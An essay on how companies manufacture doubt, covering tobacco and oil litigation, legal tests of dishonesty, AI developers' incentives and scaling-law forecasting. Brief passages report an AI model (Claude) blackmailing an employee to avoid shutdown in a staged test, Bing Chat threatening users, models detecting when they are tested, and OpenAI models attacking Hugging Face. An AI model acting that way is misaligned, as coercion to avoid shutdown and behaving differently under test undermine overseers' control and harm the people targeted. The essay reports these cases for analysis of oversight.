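Companies can also cause doubt in ways other than paying for reassuring reports. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, in a paper also called *Merchants of Doubt*, consider a policymaker for whom any action has a fixed cost. A company can suggest that the environmental group warning of harm may be run by extremists, or it can set up its own think tank. Surprisingly, the company prefers a think tank that sometimes takes radical positions nobody finds credible to one that always behaves as a trustworthy moderate, because a trustworthy one would have to confirm the danger when it was real.

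The cigarette makers kept up their campaign for decades after the evidence had become overwhelming, past the point where the models suggest they might have stopped. Spreading doubt was cheap for them, as the Tobacco Institute cost its members a combined average of roughly $15 million a year. Admitting the harm would also have given evidence to every smoker who sued, a risk that the industry in Bramoullé and Orset's model does not face.

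## Deciding what makes a claim of uncertainty dishonest

A company with a strong incentive to exaggerate doubt may still be telling the truth. An overseer who suspects dishonesty should define it before reading the company's files, because a striking document makes it tempting to adopt whichever standard the document meets. For example, Brown & Williamson's "Doubt is our product" memo comes close to proving dishonesty if that means having a bad motive. The memo is weaker evidence if dishonesty means bad conduct, such as saying things the speaker had reason to know were unfounded, because its authors may have been sincere. If dishonesty means harmful effect, the memo can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how many smokers the advertisements persuaded to continue.

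### When doubt does harm

Philosophers of science have mostly asked about the effects of disagreement, particularly when it holds research back. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, first considered motive and found it a poor guide to whether disagreement harms research. Wanting money or fame can help science, because it leads researchers to pursue more lines of enquiry. Someone who cared about money and not at all about truth would be dangerous, but some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely establish what a scientist cares about.

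Their own account starts from the fact that nobody can verify a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that we should want much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Different mistakes may also harm different people. If a regulator wrongly decides that a floor sealant damages the liver, the maker loses sales, which is a "producer risk". If the regulator wrongly decides that it is safe, floor-layers get ill, which is a "public risk".

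Biddle and Leuschner conclude that disputing a hypothesis, such as the claim that the sealant damages livers, impedes science when all of the following are true:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The sceptic's research breaks an established standard of the field.
- The research avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
- Producer risks and public risks fall largely on different people.

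Toxicologists are supposed to choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical they are testing. Some industry researchers broke this standard when they tested bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, on a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Of the government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, 90% found a link with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did.

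Poor research alone doesn't do this sort of damage. A careless attack on Einstein's theory of relativity would not hold physicists up, because no powerful group would profit from repeating it. But after two critics published flawed attacks on the climate scientist Michael Mann's reconstruction of past temperatures, Joe Barton, a US congressman, demanded in 2005 that Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton had no authority to compel an answer, but Mann had to get legal help and lost time he would have spent on research.

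Critics worry about using such criteria to police science. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. In a review also titled *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman explains that each rule they consider also risks excluding useful disagreement. A rule against financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think it is hard to judge what counts as bad faith, because scientists do research for many psychological reasons.

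Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out two objections to Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions. The first is that the conditions miss some harmful dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS have done enormous harm, but their doubts hurt drug companies, so the condition about producer risks doesn't apply to them. Biddle and Leuschner can answer that they never claimed to cover every case. The second objection, that scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, is harder to answer. One group may discard as noise what another considers a signal.

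Miller suggests asking whether the researchers knew that their method was likely to rule out a particular result, a narrower test that avoids some of these disputes. In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybirds corn genetically modified to kill rootworms. After eight days almost all the ladybirds had died. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybirds. An overseer who had the dates of both experiments could object to that conclusion without knowing the researcher's motives.

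The same philosophers disagree about what to do once they have identified bad dissent. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy, while *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* (Nash, 2018) argues for doing so in some cases. An overseer can avoid part of this argument, because demanding a company's test results doesn't stop anyone from disagreeing with a scientific consensus.

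### An honest sceptic and a hired one

Suppose two toxicologists doubt that the floor sealant damages the liver. One works at a university, takes no money from the maker, and sincerely believes that other solvents explain the extra liver disease among floor-layers. When she reanalyses the data, she leaves out everyone who has ever used another solvent. Her colleagues think this breaks the normal rules, because it discards most of the sick workers. The other toxicologist is a consultant to the maker. He tests the sealant on a strain of rat that he knows is resistant to solvents and reports that it did no harm.

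Biddle and Leuschner's conditions do not distinguish between the two toxicologists. Whoever is speaking, liver disease is severe, a wrong reassurance would hurt floor-layers, and a false alarm would hurt the maker. Both toxicologists also chose methods that make a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely. If her colleagues are right about the exclusions, both broke a standard. Treating them alike may be right if the aim is to protect research, since her mistake could delay a warning for as long as his, but it would be wrong to call her dishonest.

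The conditions can also miss the hired sceptic. If the consultant did no experiments and sent the regulator only the sound studies that happened to find no harm, each study would meet the standards of the field. He might still mislead more people than she does, as the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model did.

Judging the two toxicologists by motive would separate them correctly, but the overseer can see only who paid whom. The consultant may believe his result, and the university researcher would look just as bad if she owned shares in the maker.

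Their conduct is easier to tell apart. The university researcher publishes and explains her rule for excluding workers, and gives the results with and without it. The consultant knew that his rats were resistant and left this out of his report. An overseer judging honesty should therefore look mainly at what the speaker knew, what he did to find out, and whether his statement gave a fair account of both. The likely harm matters for deciding how urgently to act on the product, which is a separate question. A regulator may have good reason to restrict the sealant even if everyone who doubts the danger is honest. Only the most serious accusation requires proof of intent to deceive.

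### States of mind in law

Courts have long had to distinguish mistakes from lies, and they have names for the states of mind in between. A person is negligent if they should have known of a substantial and unjustified risk but didn't, and reckless if they knew of the risk and went ahead. Wilful blindness is worse than recklessness and just short of actual knowledge. A person with specific intent to defraud means to deceive.

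The U.S. Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American company. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, could see no reason for withholding this from the lawyer "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

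Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The justices found this standard too loose, because a known risk may be small, and an indifferent person has done nothing to avoid the truth. They upheld the verdict anyway, because the evidence against Pentalpha met the stricter test.

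The doctrine of wilful blindness gives an overseer a legal means of dealing with some strategic ignorance, but not all of it. In the case of the sealant maker whose lawyers advised against animal tests, turning down a test that a staff toxicologist had proposed was arguably a deliberate action to avoid learning the result. But if the toxicologist had proposed it as a routine check, nobody at the company may have believed that harm was likely. A company that avoids testing early enough never forms that belief, and without it the company is not wilfully blind.

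The test works better against a company that stops looking after seeing bad results. R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970, eight years after one of its own reports had called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming". An overseer could fairly easily show that the company strongly suspected smoking was harmful, but would still have to show that it closed the laboratory to avoid confirming this.

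Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and suggested that this may depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant. But he said that evidence of wilful blindness often helps to prove actual knowledge. A company that deliberately avoids a particular test has usually guessed what it would show.

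### When an opinion misleads

Companies often present doubt as an opinion, as in "we believe the science is unsettled". In 2015 the Supreme Court considered when a company can be liable for stating an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the belief proves wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2015). According to Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* (2015), a company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion that make the statement misleading in context when left out.

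The second exception matters more for claims of uncertainty because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2015), an opinion may imply facts about the inquiry a company carried out or the knowledge it had. Suppose the sealant maker writes, "We believe nobody yet knows whether the sealant harms the liver." A regulator would reasonably assume that the company has looked into the matter and has no important evidence of its own. The company has misled the regulator about its knowledge if it has an undisclosed report of scarred rat livers, and about its inquiry if it turned down the animal tests. The overseer can make the complaint about inquiry without proving that anyone at the company thought harm was likely, so it covers some strategic ignorance that the wilful blindness test does not.

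The Court also set a limit that protects honest companies. An opinion is not misleading just because the speaker knows of a fact that points the other way, since a reasonable investor doesn't expect every fact to support it. A maker with nine reassuring studies and one ambiguous one could still say it believes the sealant is safe. The ruling covers documents that companies file when they sell securities, so a safety regulator would need a separate legal basis. The reasoning is still a good guide to what people can infer from a claim of doubt.

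### The 2009 tobacco appeal

The cigarette makers raised most of the possible defences when they appealed against Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), three D.C. Circuit judges upheld most of her decision. They ordered the two trade organisations dismissed from the case and sent back four points about the remedies.

The companies argued that their statements about second-hand smoke were good-faith opinions in an ongoing scientific dispute. Kessler had found no scientific consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1986, and some scientists still had doubts after that. The appeals judges rejected the argument because the question was whether the companies knew their statements were false or misleading, which a company can know before scientists in general agree. In 1980, for example, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper linking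 second-hand smoke to damaged airways in non-smokers and found "little to criticize". The judges also relied on the Tobacco Institute's campaign against the Japanese study, which it ran even though its own consultant had told it the study was correct. The companies did not dispute the accuracy of these findings.

The tobacco companies made a similar argument about addiction, saying they had only kept to an older, narrower definition of the word. But their representatives had also testified that nicotine did not cause "dependence", and in 1982 the Tobacco Institute had summarised testimony comparing attachment to smoking with attachment to tennis, jogging or hamburgers. The judges accepted that some of the statements were literally true, but held that a partly true statement can still be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead people about the facts.

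The companies' most important argument was that nobody had shown that any individual meant to deceive. They accused Kessler of relying on "collective intent", which would mean comparing a company's public statement with its employees' combined knowledge, and finding fraud even if no single person had intended it. The appeals judges agreed with the companies on the basic principle that a company acts only through people, so its intent depends on the state of mind of those who made, ordered or approved the statement.

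But direct proof of what someone was thinking is rare, and a court may infer it from the circumstances. The judges found the inference justified here because the companies' research repeatedly pointed to a conclusion, employees acknowledged it in internal memos, and then a chief executive or another senior official publicly stated the opposite. The memos did not need to have gone directly to that official. At the least, the judges wrote, knowledge this widespread showed that the executives had acted with reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough for fraud. In patent law, by contrast, the Supreme Court later decided that recklessness was not enough. An overseer therefore needs to check which state of mind is required by the law she enforces.

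Other evidence was more direct. Joseph Cullman had received the warning about small babies before his television interview, and in 1977 one of Philip Morris's lawyers told him that a project the companies had paid for found that smoke caused emphysema. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations admitted to its president that someone might find "that we are making false or misleading statements".

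The judges said they were "dubious" that a court could ever rely on collective intent, but they did not rule on the question because Kessler had also used the correct standard. They quoted an earlier decision that separates knowledge from intent. A court can add up the facts that various employees knew and treat the company as knowing them all, but the intent has to come from specific people. Suppose a scientist at the sealant company knows about the scarred rats, and a press officer who has never heard of them writes that there is no evidence of harm. The company arguably knew that the statement was false, but neither employee lied. A firm could exploit this by keeping its scientists away from its press office. The overseer would then have to look for the person who arranged that, or accuse the company of something less than fraud.

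The companies also repeated their argument that the public already knew smoking was dangerous, so their denials could not have mattered. The judges held that a statement matters in fraud law if a reasonable person would consider its subject important when deciding what to buy. The government did not have to prove that anyone had believed the companies. The First Amendment did not protect them either, because it does not cover fraud. The judges wrote that the companies would have had "a better argument" if their statements had been false but not deliberately so.

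The appeals court had to accept Kessler's factual findings unless they were clearly wrong, even if its judges would have decided the case differently. Its ruling is therefore stronger authority on what counts as proof of fraud than on what any particular executive was thinking.

### A scale from honest error to fraud

The legal definitions can be arranged as a scale. The responses in the last column are a matter of judgement, and an overseer can order only what her legal powers allow.

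| Grade | What the company did | Proof the overseer needs | Response it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Made a reasonable effort to find out, reported it accurately, and was wrong | Dated records of the effort and the results | No penalty; regulate the product on the best evidence available |
| Negligence | Did not know, but should have | What a competent company would have checked at the time | Order the missing test, and stop giving the company the benefit of the doubt until it is done |
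| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial risk that its claim was false and made it anyway | A warning that reached someone who made or approved the claim | Require a correction and have outsiders check later claims |
| Wilful blindness | Believed that harm was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | Evidence of both the belief and the avoidance | Treat the company as if it knew, and have an outsider run the test |
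| Concealment | Knew something relevant and kept it from those entitled to it | A dated internal record, and a duty to disclose it or a statement that it makes misleading | Compel the records and reopen decisions that relied on the claim |
| Fraud | Set out to deceive | Evidence, direct or inferred, that someone who made, ordered or approved the statement meant to deceive | Bring a fraud case and seek court orders against further deception |

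Strategic ignorance doesn't have a row of its own because its grade depends on what the company suspected. A company that avoided a test while believing harm was highly probable was wilfully blind. If it knew only of a substantial risk and still assured people there was no cause for concern, it was reckless. If it had no particular suspicion, it may have been merely negligent. The overseer should order the test in all three cases.

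Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles also applies to the overseer, because how sure she needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an unnecessary test of the sealant would waste $2 million, while failing to test a harmful sealant would cost $38 million in avoidable illness, after subtracting the price of the test. Ordering the test is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2 ÷ (2 + 38), or 5%. But if falsely accusing an honest company of fraud does three times as much damage as letting a dishonest one go, she should be more than 75% sure before making the accusation, and a court may demand more. She can therefore order a test on much weaker evidence than she would need to accuse the company of dishonesty.

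She should also grade each statement separately, because the same company can be honest in one year and fraudulent in another. The cigarette makers' 1954 claim that there was no proof against smoking may have been an honest reading of the evidence. In 1957 their research committee falsely denied that anyone had isolated benzpyrene from smoke, which was negligent if whoever drafted the denial never asked the member companies. Kessler treated Cullman's 1971 reassurance to pregnant women as a knowing falsehood, and the appeals judges cited it as an example of direct evidence.

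Lee Raymond's statement in 2000 that scientists could not make reasonable predictions about the climate is harder to classify. It contradicted his own company's research, a pattern similar to the one in the tobacco appeal, but no known document shows what he had read. Negligence is much easier to support than knowing deception, because he could have asked the company's scientists.

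## How far the comparison fits AI developers

Suppose an AI developer says that nobody can know what its next model will be able to do, and the overseer has no evidence about that developer yet. She knows what the cigarette makers and Exxon did, but two notorious cases do not show how often companies with similar incentives mislead people. They should make her more suspicious only as far as AI developers resemble those companies in ways that affect honesty. Several studies claim to have found such resemblances.

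### Money for research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the information that 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had published about themselves for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 33 professors who had written about the ethics of AI. Of these, 19 (58%) had taken money from at least one of the companies. Including graduate funding and past jobs raised the number to 32.

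The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts one small award from years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Another 16 ethics researchers gave too little information to classify, so the share among all 49 could be from 39% to 71%. Professors who worked on AI of any kind had taken company money at the same rate (48 of 83), which suggests that the companies were funding AI research in general rather than courting their critics in particular. The study also predates Anthropic's first products.

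Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money shifts research even when everyone involved is sincere, as in Holman and Bruner's model of industry funding. They don't claim that the technology companies meant to influence anyone. They point out that outsiders learned the tobacco industry's intentions only because lawsuits forced out its documents, and that no lawsuit had done the same for technology companies. They admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because well-meaning colleagues could not see how funding might sway research. That reaction may shake researchers out of complacency, but it isn't evidence that the two industries are alike.

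### Calls for more evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding more evidence can be a way to delay AI regulation, as it was with tobacco and climate change. They print three such demands with the subject blanked out, which makes them hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess who made each one. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

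The quiz shows that an old argument is being used again, but not that anyone is using it dishonestly. The members of Congress were not AI developers, and the bill did deal with future harms that nobody had yet observed. Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

There is firmer evidence of undisclosed interests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by 17 researchers, asks governments to have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name those authors or their affiliations. Policymakers needed to know about these ties, though someone with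 a stake in an AI company can still be right about evidence.

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient limits what a company can sell, while a nutrition label only makes it report what it sells. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require reporting sooner, because the reports supply the missing evidence. When a developer says that too little is known, an overseer can therefore ask whether that developer also opposes measures that would help people find out. If it does, its wish for evidence looks less sincere, although it may honestly object to the paperwork or fear that the reports will be used in a lawsuit.

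Companies could also exploit existing scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) borrows a distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other goal. He compares AI developers' conflict of interest to that of tobacco and oil companies, and wants people to call out "AI risk denial". But he surveyed the sceptics' arguments and did not investigate what they privately believed. He also concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing AI, because nobody can test them yet.

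Many scientists had doubts about superintelligence before AI companies had much reason to encourage such doubts. In 2009 a panel of experts convened by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, was sceptical that computers would design ever better computers in an "intelligence explosion". Some AI researchers had also grown wary of grand predictions after inflated promises led to funding cuts in the 1970s and 1980s. A company that wanted to play down superintelligence could quote these people, much as the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model misleads policymakers using only genuine studies. An overseer would find it very hard to prove that the company didn't share the doubts it quoted.

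### Lobbying in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs that AI companies were gaining undue influence over their regulators. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and playing down risks, and counted 249 instances. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* presents this as evidence that AI companies use "similar techniques to Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil". However, the researchers based their list partly on studies of those industries, so some of the similarity was built in.

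The choice of articles also affected the results. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had assembled because the articles dealt with this kind of influence, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped what they couldn't agree on, which is reasonable, but another team might well have reached a different total.

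Birhane and colleagues also sorted companies' and officials' justifications for their positions into 11 recurring arguments. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. Others appealed to national interest, competitiveness or the need for consistent rules. None of the 11 is that the harm is unproven, which was the cigarette makers' main argument for forty years. The study is therefore better evidence that AI companies complain about the burden of regulation than that they manufacture uncertainty. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much undue influence occurs or identify its causes.

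News reports of lobbying cannot show what a company privately knows, and honest companies lobby too. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 25% chance that a developer is concealing a danger. Suppose also that 90% of companies that conceal dangers lobby against regulation, and so do 80% of companies that conceal nothing. Learning that the developer lobbies should raise her estimate only to about 27%. Suppose instead that she finds an internal test that contradicts the developer's public claim. If she would find such a test at 30% of the companies that conceal dangers, and at 1% of the others because some contradictions have innocent explanations, her estimate should rise from 25% to 91%. Nearly all studies of AI companies' influence offer the weaker kind of evidence.

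### Developers who warn about their own products

Cigarette makers spent decades assuring customers that nobody had proved their product dangerous, whereas several AI developers say openly that theirs might be catastrophic. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a television interview that AI needed more regulation and that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about it (Fortune, 2025). In the same interview, he cited cigarette and opioid makers as an example to avoid because they had known of dangers and kept quiet.

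Anthropic also publishes results that make its product look bad, whereas Philip Morris hid most of what its German laboratory found. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a staged test in which the company put its model, Claude, in charge of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that the firm was about to shut Claude down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail him. Anthropic reported similar results for almost all of the other companies' popular models that it tested. It also disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies.

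These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't show that it discloses everything. Anthropic designed the blackmail test, chose to publish it, and could also report that Claude no longer attempted blackmail after some changes. An overseer would need to see any unpublished tests before treating Anthropic's silence on other dangers as reassuring.

One developer's candour is also poor evidence that others are candid. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Leaders' statements can change as their companies grow. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI,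 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have honestly changed his mind, since researchers learned a great deal about AI in those years.

### When the distortion runs toward danger

Some critics think the warnings themselves are misleading. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He contrasts AI executives with the cigarette company presidents who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 and went on to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw politicians’ attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms AI already causes, and to convince them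 that only the developers can control what they have made.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months afterwards she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence could reflect a strategy, but it could also reflect executives who were worried and did not want to stop alone. Kayser-Bril cites no internal documents, and he thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the warnings worked than planned them together.

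The idea that AI might destroy humanity came from outside the companies. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took it seriously before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. That makes it less likely that the warnings began as marketing, but a company can still exploit a fear that others hold sincerely. However, in 2023 and 2024 the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly played down the danger and talked about the benefits, which is not what one would expect if frightening people were good for business in general.

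Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses more on investors than on regulators. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI attract money partly because they are vague and set far in the future, so nobody can check them now. In this account, uncertainty is useful because it lets investors imagine enormous profits and politicians conclude that ordinary regulation is obsolete. The paper is theoretical and draws on AI leaders' public statements, so it can explain how vagueness might help AI developers but can't show whether any particular leader was vague on purpose.

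Amodei has been accused of exaggerating risks to help Anthropic's business. He told CBS News that people can already verify some of what the company says, that the rest depends on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". An overseer could partly check that last claim by comparing his public warnings with what Anthropic's staff write to one another. If staff privately considered catastrophe far less likely than he says, the private-public gap would run in the opposite direction from the cigarette makers'. Overseers should therefore look for exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated doubt, sometimes at the same company. Kayser-Bril points out that in a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

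### How California used the two histories

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics for advice on regulating AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses tobacco and oil as case studies. It concludes from the tobacco case that policymakers need access to companies' internal research and independent verification of it, because cigarette makers misled the public even when good studies were available. From the oil case it concludes that governments can act on forecasts before the harm arrives. One of its examples is the American Petroleum Institute. A Stanford engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", and six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

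They overstate parts of both histories. They misreport the two success rates of Exxon's projections as "63%-83% accuracy". They call the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although Glaser's 1982 report was far more cautious. And they attribute "Doubt is our product" to an executive rather than to the marketing staff who probably wrote it. Their lessons still hold after these corrections, but a legislator who relied on their account might expect dishonest doubt to be easier to recognise than it was.

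Bommasani and colleagues warn against assuming that AI developers have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. They note that many developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks that commit them to act when a model passes certain thresholds, though it is not yet clear whether they will. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. Developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, so overseers need some way to check what developers tell them, whether or not the developers are honest.

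The California Report's list of contributors also omits company ties, giving only Stanford University for Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser. Casper and colleagues had already criticised the unlisted company ties of five researchers, including Li and Liang. Still, the report recommends that developers disclose more, which one would not expect from people trying to protect the industry.

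### Five points of comparison

| | Cigarettes | Fossil fuels | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the evidence | Strong studies from the 1950s; companies disputed them until the late 1990s | Exxon briefings from 1977; public doubt until at least 2015 | Mostly a few years old |
| Has the harm occurred? | Yes | Under way, with worse expected | Some harms have; the catastrophes have not |
| Can outsiders test the product? | Yes, anyone could buy it | Yes, any scientist can study the climate | Partly after release; before release, only if the developer gives access |
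| How fast does it change? | Slowly | Hardly at all | Every few months |
| Who gains from doubt? | All the makers | All the producers | It depends on the company and on what is in doubt |

The cigarette makers' deception became clear because they repeated one claim for decades while the evidence against it grew. AI developers have not had time to build a comparable record. An overseer should not count this in their favour, since a young company that misleads people would also lack one.

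AI has already caused some of the harms that developers discuss, but not all of them. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review, list scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations as risks with established evidence. In mid-2025 they described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control as unclear but growing. OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face. A developer that called the risk of scams an open question would deserve as little patience as the Tobacco Institute did in 1970. But if a developer is unsure whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, its position is more like that of Exxon's scientists in 1982, who could estimate a danger that nobody had yet seen.

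AI models are harder for outsiders to check than cigarettes, because the developer may be the only one able to test a model before its release. Abdalla and Abdalla note that critics often need the companies' permission to study systems that the companies guard as trade secrets. In 2024, an index cited by Bommasani and colleagues gave 14 major developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Models can also often detect that someone is testing them, so even a test run in good faith may understate what a model would do in ordinary use. Tobacco and oil companies never faced this technical obstacle. An AI developer can therefore have more private knowledge than a cigarette maker and also better reasons to be unsure.

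The speed of change in AI also makes honest ignorance more likely, but it gives a dishonest developer an excuse that it can reuse with every release. A 1953 study of cigarette smoke still applied to most cigarettes ten years later, whereas a test of one AI model may be out of date when the next one appears. In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed programming projects lasting several days among the tasks that models generally could not do alone. By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

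The biggest difference is in incentives. Every cigarette maker gained if smokers doubted the link with cancer. AI developers sell capability, and dangerous capabilities are often valuable. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's risk testing, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon can usually help make vaccines too. A developer that denied the first ability would be disparaging its own product. AI companies also contradict one another in public. Anthropic publicised the blackmail attempts by its rivals' models, and in Fortune (2025) Amodei dismissed the case for open-source AI made by Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, as a "red herring". An overseer can learn from these disputes if she takes each company's commercial interests into account.

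But developers lose little by saying capabilities cannot be predicted. A customer can buy today's model without knowing what the next one will do, and an investor may be excited to hear that the next one could surprise everyone. If a model later causes an accident, the developer benefits when a court believes nobody could have foreseen it. On this claim, an AI developer's incentives are much closer to a cigarette maker's, so the overseer has good reason to check it even when she trusts the company's warnings about everything else.

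## Checking whether a capability could have been predicted

When a developer says that a model's capabilities "cannot be known in advance", an overseer first has to work out what anyone could have known, and then ask whether the developer was honest. The developer might use "capabilities" to mean the model's average error when it predicts the next word, its score on a named test, a specific dangerous skill such as breaking into a company's network, or an effect in the world, such as the number of companies that criminals break into.

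It also matters when a developer claims that a capability cannot be predicted. Before training there is no model, so engineers can only forecast. During training they can test the partly trained model. Once training ends, they can measure some things in the finished model that they previously had to guess. After release, many more people use the model, and some find abilities that nobody tested for.

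| | Before training | During training | After training, before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | Predictable from smaller models | Predictable more closely | Measured | Measured |
| Score on a named test | Often within a few points if smaller models already score above chance; otherwise poor | Within about two points on average, in small models | Measured, but only for the tools and computing budget used | Can rise as people build better tools |
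| Specific dangerous skill | Rough trend at best; easy to miss if no earlier model has it | Repeated tests can catch it appearing | A success proves it; a failure may mean weak testing | Users may find what the tests missed |
| Effect in the world | Poor | Poor | Still poor | Observable, with delay and argument about causes |

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model in training repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word. Engineers penalise each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, and they call this penalty the "loss". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. The "average prediction error" in the table is the average loss on text kept out of training.

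Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess how a sentence will continue. The rest falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual formula:

L = α × C^(−β)

Here L is the avoidable part of the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and α and β are constants that engineers estimate by training small models.

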